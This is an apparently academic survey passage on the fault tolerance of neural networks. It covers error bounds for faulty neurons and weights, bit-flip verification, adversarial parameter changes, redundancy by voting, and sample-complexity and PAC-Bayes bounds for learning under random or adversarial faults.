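The error from a neuron that stops is at most its largest normal output, but a neuron that sends arbitrary values could be off by any amount. If nothing limits those values, no network can tolerate even one such neuron, because a large enough value outweighs all the other signals. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume that each connection can carry a signal of at most C. In the two-layer example, a C of 5 raises the bound from 0.145 to 0.725. Digital number formats also impose a limit, but the largest number in FP16 is 65,504, which is too large to give a useful bound.

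Parameter faults do less harm than this in a sigmoid network, since a neuron with damaged incoming weights still produces an output between 0 and 1. Many modern networks instead use the ReLU function, which returns the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so its output has no upper limit.

The bound also applies to a single damaged connection. If a weight changes by d and the signal it multiplies is at most 1, the receiving neuron's sum changes by at most d and its output by at most K × d. The damaged weight therefore counts as a faulty neuron in the receiving layer, with C equal to K × d. In the example, deleting a weight of 0.2 between the hidden layers changes the network's output by at most 0.2 × 1/4 × 0.1 = 0.005.

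For a bit flip, d depends on the number format. If the same weights are stored as eight-bit integers, with 127 representing 0.2, flipping the top bit changes a weight by about 0.2, so the limit is again about 0.005. In FP16, a flip can change the weight by tens of thousands, but the sigmoid still keeps the receiving neuron's error below 1, so the network's output changes by at most 0.1.

The same calculation works for rounding, except that every neuron is slightly wrong. If rounding changes each hidden neuron's output by up to 0.01, the second layer contributes at most 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the final error, and the first layer contributes at most 0.005.

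### Why the bound can be too pessimistic

The calculation is quick because it needs only the network's weights and shape, not test inputs. But it assumes the worst case, in which the faults hit the neurons with the largest weights, every healthy neuron is at the steepest part of its activation curve, and all the errors push the output in the same direction. In a real network, some of the errors cancel. If five of the ten output weights in the example were 0.1 and five were −0.1, an equal error in all ten second-layer neurons would not change the output.

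El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call their bound tight, meaning that some networks and inputs reach it. They and other colleagues later objected that it is tight only for a network with the fewest possible neurons. Their objection is too strong for adversarial faults, because the bound is exact for the 100 equal neurons even though half of them are spare. It is much more persuasive for random faults, which would almost never remove 51 of those neurons.

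### Random failures in wide networks

El-Mhamdi and colleagues ask how likely the loss is to rise by more than a stated amount, rather than considering the worst case. They assume that each neuron in a layer fails independently with probability p and outputs 0 when it fails. They prove that even estimating the average error to a fixed accuracy is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every network.

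They therefore restrict the problem to rare failures, with p no higher than about one in 1,000, and to layers of at least about 100 neurons. They also assume that as the layers get wider, neighbouring neurons compute nearly the same thing, so the network approaches a smooth "continuous limit". Each neuron's influence then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which rules out a single point of failure.

These assumptions justify a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its slope there and treats curvature as a small correction. The point here is the intact network. Let sᵢ be the change in output that the slope predicts if neuron i stops. Then

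average error ≈ p × Σ sᵢ

variance of the error ≈ p × Σ sᵢ²

The expansion leaves out terms for interactions between failures, which are small when both p and 1/n are small. The calculation takes about as long as running the network once.

For the 100 equal neurons with p = 0.1, each sᵢ is −0.01. The formulas give an average error of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.032, close to the exact value of 0.03. With 10,000 neurons contributing 0.0001 each, the average stays at −0.1 but the standard deviation falls to 0.0032. Extra width makes the damage more predictable but does not reduce the average, so it cannot help if the average is already unacceptable.

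By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an error exceeds its average by t or more is at most the variance divided by t². For the 100 neurons, the decision can change only if the output falls by at least 0.4 more than its average fall, so the chance is at most 0.0009/0.4², or about 0.6 per cent. The true chance is below 10⁻²⁴, so this bound is still very loose. Taking the median output of three copies that fail independently lowers the bound to about one in 10,000, because the median can be wrong only if at least two copies are wrong.

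El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained sigmoid networks of about 100 neurons to read handwritten digits, with different amounts of dropout. Dropout makes networks more fault-tolerant, so a good measure should rank the networks by how much dropout they were trained with. The new variance formula put 3.6 per cent of pairs in the wrong order, compared with between 25 and 32 per cent for an older worst-case bound based on the overall size of each layer's weights. The new formula for the average error did worse than both, with 41 per cent of pairs in the wrong order.

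They also compared three large image classifiers on a single image and found that those with wider layers tolerated failures better, as the theory predicts. The formulas roughly predicted the size of the error for one of them, VGG16. However, the experiments used failure rates of 1 and 5 per cent, well above those the theory assumes. VGG16 also normally uses ReLU, for which they say the Taylor approximation fails.

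As stated, the guarantee holds only when 1/n lies between p² and p, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 requires layers of at least 10,000 neurons. It also does not cover language models with super weights. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also use their formula as a penalty during training, which encourages networks to meet the assumptions.

### Estimating the worst small change

The same kind of approximation can estimate an adversary's most damaging choice of parameter changes. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, consider changes that affect at most n parameters and have a fixed total size. As in the searches for damaging bits, they multiply each parameter's gradient by its change and add up the results to estimate the total rise in loss.

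The worst choice under this approximation is easy to find. If the gradients are 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1, and an adversary can change two parameters by up to 0.1 each, the adversary raises the first and lowers the second by 0.1, for an estimated rise in loss of 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.07. If the limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes, the adversary changes the same two parameters in proportion to their gradients, and the estimate is 0.1 × √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.054.

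Random changes do much less damage than the worst change of the same overall size, because most of them point in directions that hardly affect the loss. In a network with a million parameters, a random change typically has about a thousandth of the worst change's estimated effect. Sun and colleagues compared random and worst-case changes on the image classifier ResNet-34, which was 72.5 per cent accurate when intact.

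| Parameters changed | Largest change to each | Accuracy after random change (%) | Accuracy after worst estimated change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | about 72.5 | 22.2 |
| All | 0.01 | 30.3 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 72.5 | 67.5 |
| 100 | 1 | about 72.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

In the last row, the random changes do almost as much damage as the chosen ones, so the direction of the changes hardly matters once they are large enough. The method also identifies the most sensitive parts of a network. In both ResNet-34 and a translation model, these were the normalization layers, which rescale values as they pass through the network.

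Sun and colleagues prove that the estimate's relative error approaches zero as the change gets smaller, provided that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped near the trained weights. The relative error also grows as the gradient gets smaller, which is a problem because training drives gradients towards zero. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.02 and a curvature of 4. Based on the gradient alone, lowering the weight by 1 should reduce the loss by 0.02, but the curvature adds ½ × 4 × 1² = 2, so the loss rises by 1.98.

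Large bit flips change a weight too much for the estimate to be reliable. Even in the eight-bit scheme that *SANAI* uses, flipping the top bit moves a weight by half of its range. Including the curvature does not solve the problem, because curvature also describes the loss only near the original weights. The estimate is therefore useful for choosing which faults to test, but it can't show that the untested ones are harmless.

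Training against small worst-case changes has a similar weakness. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues, 2026) found that this training protected best against small random noise in the weights but performed poorly against large noise.

### Proving that no allowed fault does harm

The goal of formal verification is a proof that covers every allowed fault and every input in a chosen region. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents BFAVerifier, a tool for producing such proofs for bit flips in any single parameter of a quantized network.

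BFAVerifier checks many possible bit flips at once by replacing a parameter with a range of values, instead of testing a separate damaged copy of the network for each flip. For example, flipping one bit of the integer 85 (01010101 in binary) gives −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117. The tool puts negative and non-negative values in separate ranges and calculates upper and lower limits for every neuron as the parameter moves through each range. If the correct answer always keeps the highest score, no flip in that parameter can change the decision.

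The ranges also contain values that no flip can produce, so the limits may be too loose to prove anything. When that happens, BFAVerifier splits the range and tries again. If the proof is still incomplete, it uses mixed-integer linear programming, an exact but slower method that either completes the proof or finds a fault and an input that change the decision. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample of parameters in eight-bit networks, the range method took about 15 GPU-hours, compared with 488 for checking each flip separately.

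The following results cover every parameter in each network, damaged one at a time by flipping up to one, two or four bits. Each task combines one network, one limit on flips, and either an input region or a safety rule. The collision-avoidance networks advise unmanned aircraft, and all of them satisfied the safety rules used in these tasks before any bits were flipped.

| Network | Parameters | Tasks | Proved safe | Harmful fault found | Out of time |
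|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | about 13,000 each | 165 | 14 | 133 | 18 |
| Digits, three hidden layers of 100 | 109,700 | 360 | 316 | 10 | 34 |
| Digits, five hidden layers of 100 | 129,900 | 360 | 296 | 10 | 54 |

In the collision-avoidance tests, the tool proved at least 98 per cent of the individual parameters safe on average for every rule, but a proof for the whole network fails if even one parameter is vulnerable. Network size was again a poor predictor of safety. In tests with a single flipped bit and unaltered images, an eight-bit digit-recognition network with three hidden layers of 50 neurons passed all 20 tasks, while one with five such layers failed all 20.

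Each task in the table had a time limit of one hour. For the two larger digit networks, the range analysis took about 12 minutes on average for a single image and 34 minutes when each pixel could also vary slightly. A language model with eight billion parameters is about 60,000 times the size of the largest network in the table. Analyzing faults in two parameters at once is also very difficult, because the largest digit network has about 8.4 billion pairs of parameters. Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast in every case is unlikely to exist.

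The problem becomes harder still if many parameters can take any value within a range, as they might in an analogue chip. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) attributes the difficulty to multiplying unknowns together. In ordinary verification the weights are known, so each neuron's sum contains only unknown signals multiplied by known numbers. If the weights are unknown too, a sum in the second layer can contain products such as w₂ × w₁ × x. The verifier then has to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution, which theorists believe is harder than any NP-complete problem.

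Wurm proves that verification is this hard even for networks without any nonlinear function, which are easy to verify when their weights are fixed. It is still this hard when each parameter can vary only within a very narrow range. Current exact verifiers rely on linear arithmetic, so they would need to change fundamentally to handle such faults. The result concerns the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier to verify. It also does not apply directly to bit flips, because they leave a finite number of values to check.

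Methods that accept looser bounds can account for changes to many weights at once. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (2020) extends linear bounds from changes in the input to changes at any point in the calculation. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), an early version of the paper by Tsai and colleagues, instead calculates a worst-case bound layer by layer. Because their bounds are loose, these methods can fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

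### Reliable computation from unreliable parts

The calculations so far apply to a given network. Theorists have also studied whether engineers can build a reliable computation when every part of it can fail, including the parts that correct errors. In the 1950s, John von Neumann approached this problem by carrying out each step several times and taking majority votes, using voting components that also make errors.

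Suppose a voter receives three independent copies of a signal, each wrong with probability q, and reverses its own result with probability e. At least two copies are wrong with probability 3q² − 2q³, so the voter's output is wrong with probability

q′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3q² − 2q³)

If e is 0.01 and q starts at 0.1, one round of voting lowers the error to 0.037 and a second lowers it to 0.014, provided that each round has three independent copies. Further rounds bring it close to 0.0103, slightly above the voter's own error rate. If e is 0.2, each round raises the error, which approaches 0.5, no better than guessing. Repeated three-way voting keeps errors under control in a computation of any length if e is below the threshold of 1/6. Above that threshold, the signal is eventually lost.

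Zlokapa and colleagues (2022), in *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks*, prove a similar result for neurons. They distinguish error correction, which uses perfect neurons to repair a damaged signal, from fault tolerance, in which the neurons doing the repair are faulty too. Using a modified form of codes observed in the brain, they show that a network can carry out any computation reliably if each neuron's faultiness is below a sharp threshold. They also estimate this threshold numerically and find that noisy biological neurons fall below it. *Quantum error correction and biological error correction* (2026) compares the threshold with those in quantum computing, where accurate computation also requires a low enough error rate and enough redundant components.

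This gives some support to the old comparison with the brain, but the guarantee depends on a special arrangement of neurons that nothing in ordinary training favors. Running a network three times with the same damaged weight produces the same error each time, so voting helps only if each run uses a separately stored copy of the weights. Even then, an adversary who can damage two of the three copies in the same way controls the vote, however rare random faults are.

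## How much data is needed when faults are random

If a network fails its tests, the engineer can look for better parameters, but has only a finite sample of examples to judge them by. Wu and colleagues prove a bound on how many examples are needed to find parameters whose risk under random faults is close to the lowest the architecture allows. The bound is the same as the standard one for ordinary learning, up to a constant factor.

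### Minimizing the average faulty loss

When faults are random, each setting w has a single fault distribution p_w, and the faulty loss on an example is the probability that the damaged network gets it wrong. The natural rule is to average this probability over the n examples in the sample and choose the setting with the lowest average:

minimize R̂_U(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ_U(w; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Wu and colleagues call this fault-tolerant empirical risk minimization. They illustrate it with a single step-function neuron whose weights each change sign independently with a fixed probability.

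Suppose this probability is 0.1, and the examples are again (1, 1, 1) with label 1 and (−1, −1, −1) with label 0. Without faults, the weights (3, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1) both classify these inputs correctly. With (3, 1, 1), the first weight determines the sign of the sum, so the neuron errs whenever that weight flips, which is 10 per cent of the time. With (1, 1, 1), the neuron errs only when at least two weights flip, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8 per cent. The ordinary training loss is 0 for both settings, but the fault-tolerant rule ranks (1, 1, 1) higher.

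### Turning faults into mixtures

The proof begins by removing the faults from the problem. Let g_w(x) be the probability that the damaged network outputs 1 on input x:

g_w(x) = E_{w′∼p_w} [ h(w′, x) ]

The damaged network outputs 1 with probability g_w(x), so it errs with probability g_w(x) when the correct label y is 0 and 1 − g_w(x) when y is 1. In both cases the faulty loss equals |g_w(x) − y|, so learning under random faults is the same as learning the functions g_w without faults.

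The network cannot compute most of these functions. For the weights (1, 1, 1), g_w is 0.972 on the first input and 0.028 on the second, but the neuron can output only 0 or 1. Each g_w is a mixture, or weighted average, of functions in the hypothesis class. A class has many more mixtures than members, so one might expect learning to need more data.

### Rademacher complexity

To rule this out, the proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class H can fit random noise. Give each of n inputs a sign εᵢ, which is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin, and look for the function whose outputs agree best with the signs:

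Rad_n(H) = sup_{x₁,…,xₙ} E_ε [ sup_{h∈H} (1/n) Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The outer supremum uses the inputs on which the class fits noise best. For example, the threshold class from earlier can label the points 3 and 5 as (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), but not (1, 0).

| Signs for 3 and 5 | Best sum for thresholds | Best sum if (1, 0) is also possible |
|---|---|---|
| +, + | 2 | 2 |
| +, − | 0 | 1 |
| −, + | 1 | 1 |
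| −, − | 0 | 0 |
| Average divided by n | 0.375 | 0.5 |

As the number of inputs n grows, a class of fixed VC dimension d fits the signs less closely, and its complexity is at most a constant times √(d/n).

Mixtures cannot fit the signs any better than the functions they are made of. For any fixed signs,

Σ εᵢ g_w(xᵢ) = E_{w′∼p_w} [ Σ εᵢ h(w′, xᵢ) ] ≤ sup_{h∈H} Σ εᵢ h(xᵢ)

because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers averaged. An equal mixture of the labellings (0, 0) and (1, 1), for example, outputs ½ on both points. When both signs are positive its sum is 1, but (1, 1) alone reaches 2. Averaging the inequality over all signs shows that the class of mixtures has a Rademacher complexity no higher than Rad_n(H). Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the general version of this lemma in their textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014).

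### From complexity to a number of examples

The rest of the proof is standard and uses a second sample from the same distribution. On average, the largest gap between true risk and sample risk is no bigger than the largest gap between the two samples' risks. Swapping the i-th examples of the two samples does not change their joint distribution, so one can multiply each difference between paired losses by a random sign. Bounding the two samples' terms separately then shows that the average largest gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. Each loss is either g_w(x) or 1 − g_w(x), and neither reversing the sign nor adding 1 changes the complexity.

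Replacing one example moves the largest gap by at most 1/n, so the gap rarely strays far from its average. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true and sample risks of every setting therefore differ by at most some γ of order

√(d/n) + √(log(1/δ)/n)

Let ŵ be the setting with the lowest sample risk and w* the best setting in the class. Then

R_U(ŵ) ≤ R̂_U(ŵ) + γ ≤ R̂_U(w*) + γ ≤ R_U(w*) + 2γ

The middle step holds because no setting has a lower sample risk than ŵ. Requiring 2γ to be at most ε and solving for n gives Theorem 1 of Wu and colleagues: the sample complexity is at most of order

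(d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

A neuron with d weights and no bias has VC dimension d, so the bound for the example with changing signs is also d, even though flipping signs can produce 2^d different neurons from one setting of the weights.

Faults can even reduce the number of examples needed. If a fault always erased every weight, all settings would behave identically and the engineer would need no examples. The argument also extends beyond yes-or-no labels to any bounded loss, because the loss under faults is an average of ordinary losses and averaging cannot raise the complexity.

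### Conditions and limits of the theorem

The theorem requires the damaged network to stay in the hypothesis class, since otherwise g_w is not a mixture of functions in the class. Suppose every intact network outputs 0 on all inputs, but faulty wiring makes each parameter setting produce a different labelling of 1,000 inputs, and each possible labelling comes from some setting. The intact class has VC dimension 0, but finding the best setting requires learning the 1,000 labels. Adding the damaged functions to the class makes the theorem apply, but raises the VC dimension.

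The fault distribution must also be fixed for each w, because the averaging step requires the same p_w for every input. If an adversary chooses new damage for each input, that step fails and learning can require much more data.

The engineer must know p_w or be able to draw faults from it. A small error in the assumed distribution does limited harm. If the assumed and true probabilities of every possible event differ by at most τ, the chosen setting's excess risk grows by at most 2τ. If three weights each flip with probability 0.1 and the engineer assumed 0.09, τ is at most 0.03. A large error can ruin the result, as happened when Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern of bit flips and tested it on others.

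Even a perfect learner only gets close to the best setting available, and the best may be poor. On the two examples above, the lowest possible risk is 2.8 per cent when signs flip with probability 0.1 and 21.6 per cent when they flip with probability 0.3. At 0.5, every setting has a risk of exactly 50 per cent. More data cannot lower these limits, so an engineer who wants a lower risk needs more redundancy or better hardware.

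The theorem also does not account for computing time. The number of possible sign-change patterns doubles with every added weight, so calculating the faulty loss exactly soon becomes impractical. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating it from randomly drawn faults, then adjusting the weights step by step to lower the estimate. They offer this as a heuristic, without a guarantee that it finds the minimum.

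### Bounding the risk of a noisy network directly

The bound in Theorem 1 is too weak to be useful in practice for large networks. The VC dimension of a network of step-function neurons can be about as large as its number of weights, or somewhat larger. With a million weights and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives 400 million examples before multiplying by any constant factor.

PAC-Bayes bounds avoid counting parameters. Before seeing the data, the engineer fixes a probability distribution P over parameter settings, called the prior. After training, the engineer chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, which may depend on the data. The classical theorem, whose conditions *Sparsity-aware generalization theory for deep neural networks* (2023) sets out, applies to losses between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

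average risk under Q ≤ average sample risk under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) )

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far Q has moved from P. The bound applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random from Q. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes this as a mismatch, because most users care about one particular network. For fault tolerance, though, the engineer wants a bound that covers random variation in the weights. If Q is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on the trained weights w, a draw from Q is the trained network with noise on every weight, as in an analogue chip, and the average risk under Q is the fault-tolerant risk.

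If P is centred on zero and both distributions have standard deviation σ for every weight, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Suppose this sum is 100, the noise σ is 0.5, and there are 50,000 examples. The divergence is 100/(2 × 0.25) = 200. With δ = 0.05, the square root is

√( (200 + 13.8) / 99,998 ) ≈ 0.046

The gap is therefore about 4.6 percentage points. If the noisy network misclassifies 10 per cent of the training examples, its true risk is at most 14.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

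The gap depends heavily on the noise:

| Noise σ | Divergence | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 20,000 | 45 |
| 0.02 | 125,000 | 112 |

A bound above 100 per cent is called vacuous because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent. Oddly, the guarantee gets worse as the noise gets smaller. This is a weakness of the method, since Theorem 1 has no such effect.

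The number of parameters also matters indirectly. A network with a squared norm of 100 could have 100 weights of size 1 or a million weights of size 0.01. Noise of 0.5 is half the size of each weight in the first network and 50 times the size of each weight in the second. The gap is 4.6 points for both, but with this noise the second network would almost certainly do no better than guessing, even on the training examples.

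A better prior reduces the divergence. In *Deterministic PAC-Bayesian generalization bounds for deep networks via generalizing noise-resilience* (2019), Nagarajan and Kolter centre the prior on the initial random weights, so that only the distance the weights move during training counts. If the squared distance is 25 instead of 100, the divergence in the example falls to 50 and the gap to 2.5 points.

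The theorem also covers bit flips, but the simplest choice of prior gives a bound too large to be useful. If P makes every bit pattern equally likely and each stored bit flips with probability 0.01, the divergence is about 0.64 per bit. For a network with 5.5 million eight-bit weights, like the one Stutz and colleagues tested, that comes to 28 million. With 50,000 examples, the bound on the gap would be about 1,700 percentage points.

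### Flat minima

A PAC-Bayes bound is useful when the network keeps a low sample error under large noise. This happens when training ends in a wide, flat part of the loss surface, known as a flat minimum. If hᵢ is the curvature of the loss for weight i, small independent noise raises the average loss at a minimum by about

½ × σ² × Σ hᵢ

For two weights with curvatures 0.1 and 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average rise in loss is ½ × 0.01 × 4.1, or about 0.02. Interactions between weights don't add to this average, because the product of two independent errors with mean zero also has mean zero. Flatness therefore measures tolerance to small random noise almost by definition. One measure in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) is based on the largest Gaussian noise that changes the error by no more than a set amount. An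 engineer could use this measure unchanged as a fault-tolerance test.

Researchers took up flat minima for a different reason, hoping that such minima also predict good performance on new examples. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) traces one argument to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber. The weights at a flat minimum need little precision, so the network can be described briefly, and simpler models tend to generalize better. In the similar PAC-Bayes argument, a flat minimum permits a larger σ, which reduces the divergence.

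Ordinary training may have some preference for flat minima. The usual explanation, according to *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026), is the randomness of training on small batches of examples. *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima* (2026) explains that even without that randomness, training with steps of finite size η has nearly the same effect as adding η/4 times the squared gradient to the loss. But these effects are evidently too weak to produce much fault tolerance. When Jacobson and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18 in the ordinary way, its accuracy with clean weights rose until the end of training, but its accuracy under weight noise peaked earlier and then declined.

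### The rescaling objection

Dinh and colleagues raised the best-known objection to flatness as a theory of generalization, which is that many networks can be rescaled without changing what they compute, and rescaling changes their flatness. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that computes w₂ × max(w₁x, 0). Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 leaves every output the same.

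Suppose the weights are (1, 1), so that the output equals x for positive x, and each weight has noise of 0.1. The slope of the output then has a standard deviation of about 0.14. Rescaling the weights to (10, 0.1) raises this to about 1, because the same noise in w₂ is now multiplied by 10. The PAC-Bayes divergence also rises, from 100 to about 5,000. Without the noise, though, the two networks make identical predictions, so they do equally well on new data.

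This is a serious problem for explaining generalization by flatness, but much less of one for fault tolerance, because the rescaled network is more fragile to noise of a fixed size and a useful measure has to reflect that.

The measure must also match the fault. On hardware where noise is proportional to the weights, the weight pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are equally tolerant, since a 10 per cent error in either weight changes the slope by 10 per cent. Jacobson and colleagues scale their noise to the largest weight in each group, so that larger weights alone do not make a network more tolerant.

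One reply to the objection is to make the bound independent of scale. Rouchouse and colleagues do this by searching for the rescaling that gives the smallest divergence. They rescale the noise together with the weights, so the noisy network behaves exactly as before and the bound still applies to the original noise. In their experiments, the divergence typically fell to about a quarter of its original value and the bound to about half.

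*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) replaces flatness with a geometric measure that does not depend on how the parameters are written. This is attractive for explaining generalization, but the measure cannot be used to determine which of two equivalent parameter settings better withstands noise of a fixed size.

### Bounds for real networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy adjusted Q to make the bound as small as possible, and obtained error bounds below 100 per cent for noisy networks with millions of parameters and far fewer training examples. An engineer has less freedom to adjust Q, because the hardware determines the noise.

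Later results vary widely. Rouchouse and colleagues tested digit classifiers with 25,000 to 1.5 million parameters and an image classifier with about 5.2 million. Some of their bounds were below 100 per cent before rescaling, and others fell below it afterwards. In *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026), the classical bounds became vacuous at about 100,000 parameters. For a network with 4.2 million parameters, the classical bound was 947 per cent and the measured test error was 0.8 per cent. A new method gave a bound of 8.8 per cent for the same network by comparing distributions over data instead of weights, so it does not obviously bound the risk under a given weight noise.

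Two bounds for damaged weights are harder to use as guarantees. Jacobson and colleagues bound the risk under one level of noise by the training loss under a higher level, σ, plus a term that grows with ‖w‖²/σ². They assume that more noise means a higher true loss. Their theorem specifies the extra term only as an increasing function, so it implies a trade-off but doesn't give a numerical bound.

Their experiments support the prediction that training with more noise than the hardware will produce can improve accuracy. On a task with 100 image categories and a noise level of 0.07 in use, accuracy was 47.1 per cent after training without noise, 59.4 per cent after training at 0.07, and 61.4 per cent after training at 0.08. The last difference is smaller than the variation between noise draws, but at every nonzero noise level they tested, some higher training level gave at least slightly higher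 accuracy. This is consistent with Theorem 1, which guarantees that matching the expected faults is nearly optimal once there is enough data. With a network of millions of weights, 50,000 images are far too few for that guarantee to apply.

Tsai and colleagues bound the risk under the worst small change to the weights. Their bound contains products of the sizes of the layers' weight matrices, which can grow quickly with depth. They call the bound non-vacuous because it falls as the training set grows, which is a weaker claim than saying it is below 100 per cent. Their main experiments used a four-layer digit classifier.

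These bounds are therefore sometimes informative for small image classifiers, but they are far from certifying a language model with billions of weights on faulty hardware. An engineer who has already chosen a network can get a much tighter guarantee from a test set. If they test it on 10,000 examples not used to train or choose the network, with a new random fault for each, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true fault-tolerant risk is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error. This holds for a network of any size, provided the injected faults follow the same distribution as the real ones.

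## How much data is needed when an adversary picks the faults

Random faults do not increase the number of examples a learner needs, because the faulty loss is an average of ordinary losses. An adversary who sees each input instead picks the damaged network with the highest loss on that input. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of examples needed can then grow in proportion to the number of faults the adversary can choose from. Deletions have enough structure to need far less data than this growth would imply, even though a small network has an astronomical number of possible deletions.

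### Why each possible fault can cost an example

The proof uses a class of models in which model w outputs 1 on the input w and 0 on every other whole number. The class can label any single point both ways, but no model outputs 1 on two points, so the VC dimension is 1.

Let B be the number of faults that can strike each model. For B = 2, the construction uses the inputs 1 to 6, which form 15 pairs. Wu and colleagues assign a different pair to each of the models 1 to 15 and give all other models the same pair as model 1. A model's pair lists the models that a fault can turn it into. If model 7 has the pair {2, 5}, the adversary can turn it into model 2 or model 5. The correct label is always 0, so the adversary causes an error on input 2 by choosing model 2 and on input 5 by choosing model 5, but cannot cause an error on the other four inputs. Each model's faulty loss is therefore 1 on the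 two inputs in its pair and 0 elsewhere.

Only four of the six points occur in the data, all equally often. The learner knows every model's pair but not which four points occur. The best model's pair is the two missing points, and its fault-tolerant risk is 0. To find this model, the learner has to work out which points never occur, and a few examples give little information about that.

Suppose the learner has seen the points 1 and 4. It should avoid every pair that contains either point, which leaves the six pairs made from 2, 3, 5 and 6. Two of these four points occur in the data, but the learner cannot tell which. One of the six pairs contains neither of those two and has a risk of 0, four contain one and have a risk of 1/4, and one contains both and has a risk of 1/2. The average risk is 1/4, and no way of choosing among the six pairs can improve on it.

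| Different points seen | Lowest possible average risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 3/10 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/6 |
| 4 | 0 |

For larger B, the construction uses 3B points, of which 2B occur in the data, and each model's fault list contains B points. A learner that has seen k different points has an average risk of at least

(2B − k) / (2(3B − k))

This is at least 1/4 whenever k is at most B, and B examples reveal at most B points. So for at least one choice of the 2B points, the average risk after B examples is at least 1/4, although the best model has a risk of 0. Because risk cannot exceed 1, it is then at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The number of examples needed for an excess risk below 1/8 therefore grows at least in proportion to B, even with a VC dimension of 1.

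Without faults, this learning problem would be trivial. Each model outputs 1 on at most one of the 2B points, so if B is 1,000, every model has a risk of at most 0.05 per cent before any training. The same limit holds if one of the model's 1,000 faults occurs at random, each with equal probability. Learning needs extra data only because the adversary can choose a different fault for each input.

The argument resembles one for altered inputs in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019), where a learner can avoid the difficulty by returning a predictor outside the class. Wu and colleagues require the learner to return a model from the class, because the fault map describes damage only to models in the class.

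The fault lists in this construction are also arbitrary. Models 7 and 8 can have no faults in common, whereas two real networks with nearly equal weights usually degrade in similar ways when the same memory cell fails. The lower bound shows that any guarantee that covers every fault map must grow with B, but this may not hold for guarantees that cover only realistic faults.

### Counting patterns with Sauer's lemma

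Wu and colleagues also prove that a number of examples proportional to B is enough, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof relies on Sauer's lemma, which limits how many labellings a class can produce. If the class has VC dimension d, then on n points it produces at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (n + 1)^d

different labellings, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n points. The threshold functions from earlier have VC dimension 1, so they can label ten points in at most 11 ways, out of 1,024 conceivable ones.

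If a parameter setting w has B damaged versions, the adversary causes an error on an example whenever at least one of them outputs the wrong label. The labellings that the B damaged versions give to the sample therefore determine all of w's faulty losses. Every damaged version belongs to the class, so each labelling is one of at most (n + 1)^d possibilities, and a list of B labellings is one of at most (n + 1)^(Bd). The settings in the class therefore produce at most (n + 1)^(Bd) different patterns of faulty loss on this sample, even if the class is infinite.

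Massart's lemma turns this count into a Rademacher complexity. For one fixed pattern of 0s and 1s, the sum of the random signs it selects is typically no larger than about √n. The best of M patterns can do better, but only by a factor of about √(2 ln M), so the complexity is at most √(2 ln M / n). Substituting the count gives

√( 2Bd ln(n + 1) / n )

From here the proof continues as it does for random faults. It gives Theorem 2 of Wu and colleagues, a sample complexity of order

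(B × d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

up to logarithmic factors. The learner achieves it by choosing the setting with the lowest average faulty loss on the sample. Because of the lower bound, no general theorem can replace B by anything that grows more slowly.

Their theorem has a weaker version for intermediate cases, where U(w) contains up to B probability distributions and the adversary picks one. The expected output of a damaged network is then a fraction, so the proof can no longer count labellings. Instead, it replaces the largest of B mixtures with the sum of all B, each with its own random signs, which multiplies the complexity by B and the number of examples needed by B².

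In the earlier example, weights fail independently at an unknown rate of up to 1 per cent, which allows infinitely many distributions. Rounding the rate to the nearest tenth of a percentage point leaves 11 distributions. If the neuron has 20 weights, the rounding changes the probability of any event by at most one percentage point. With 11 distributions, the theorem multiplies d by 121.

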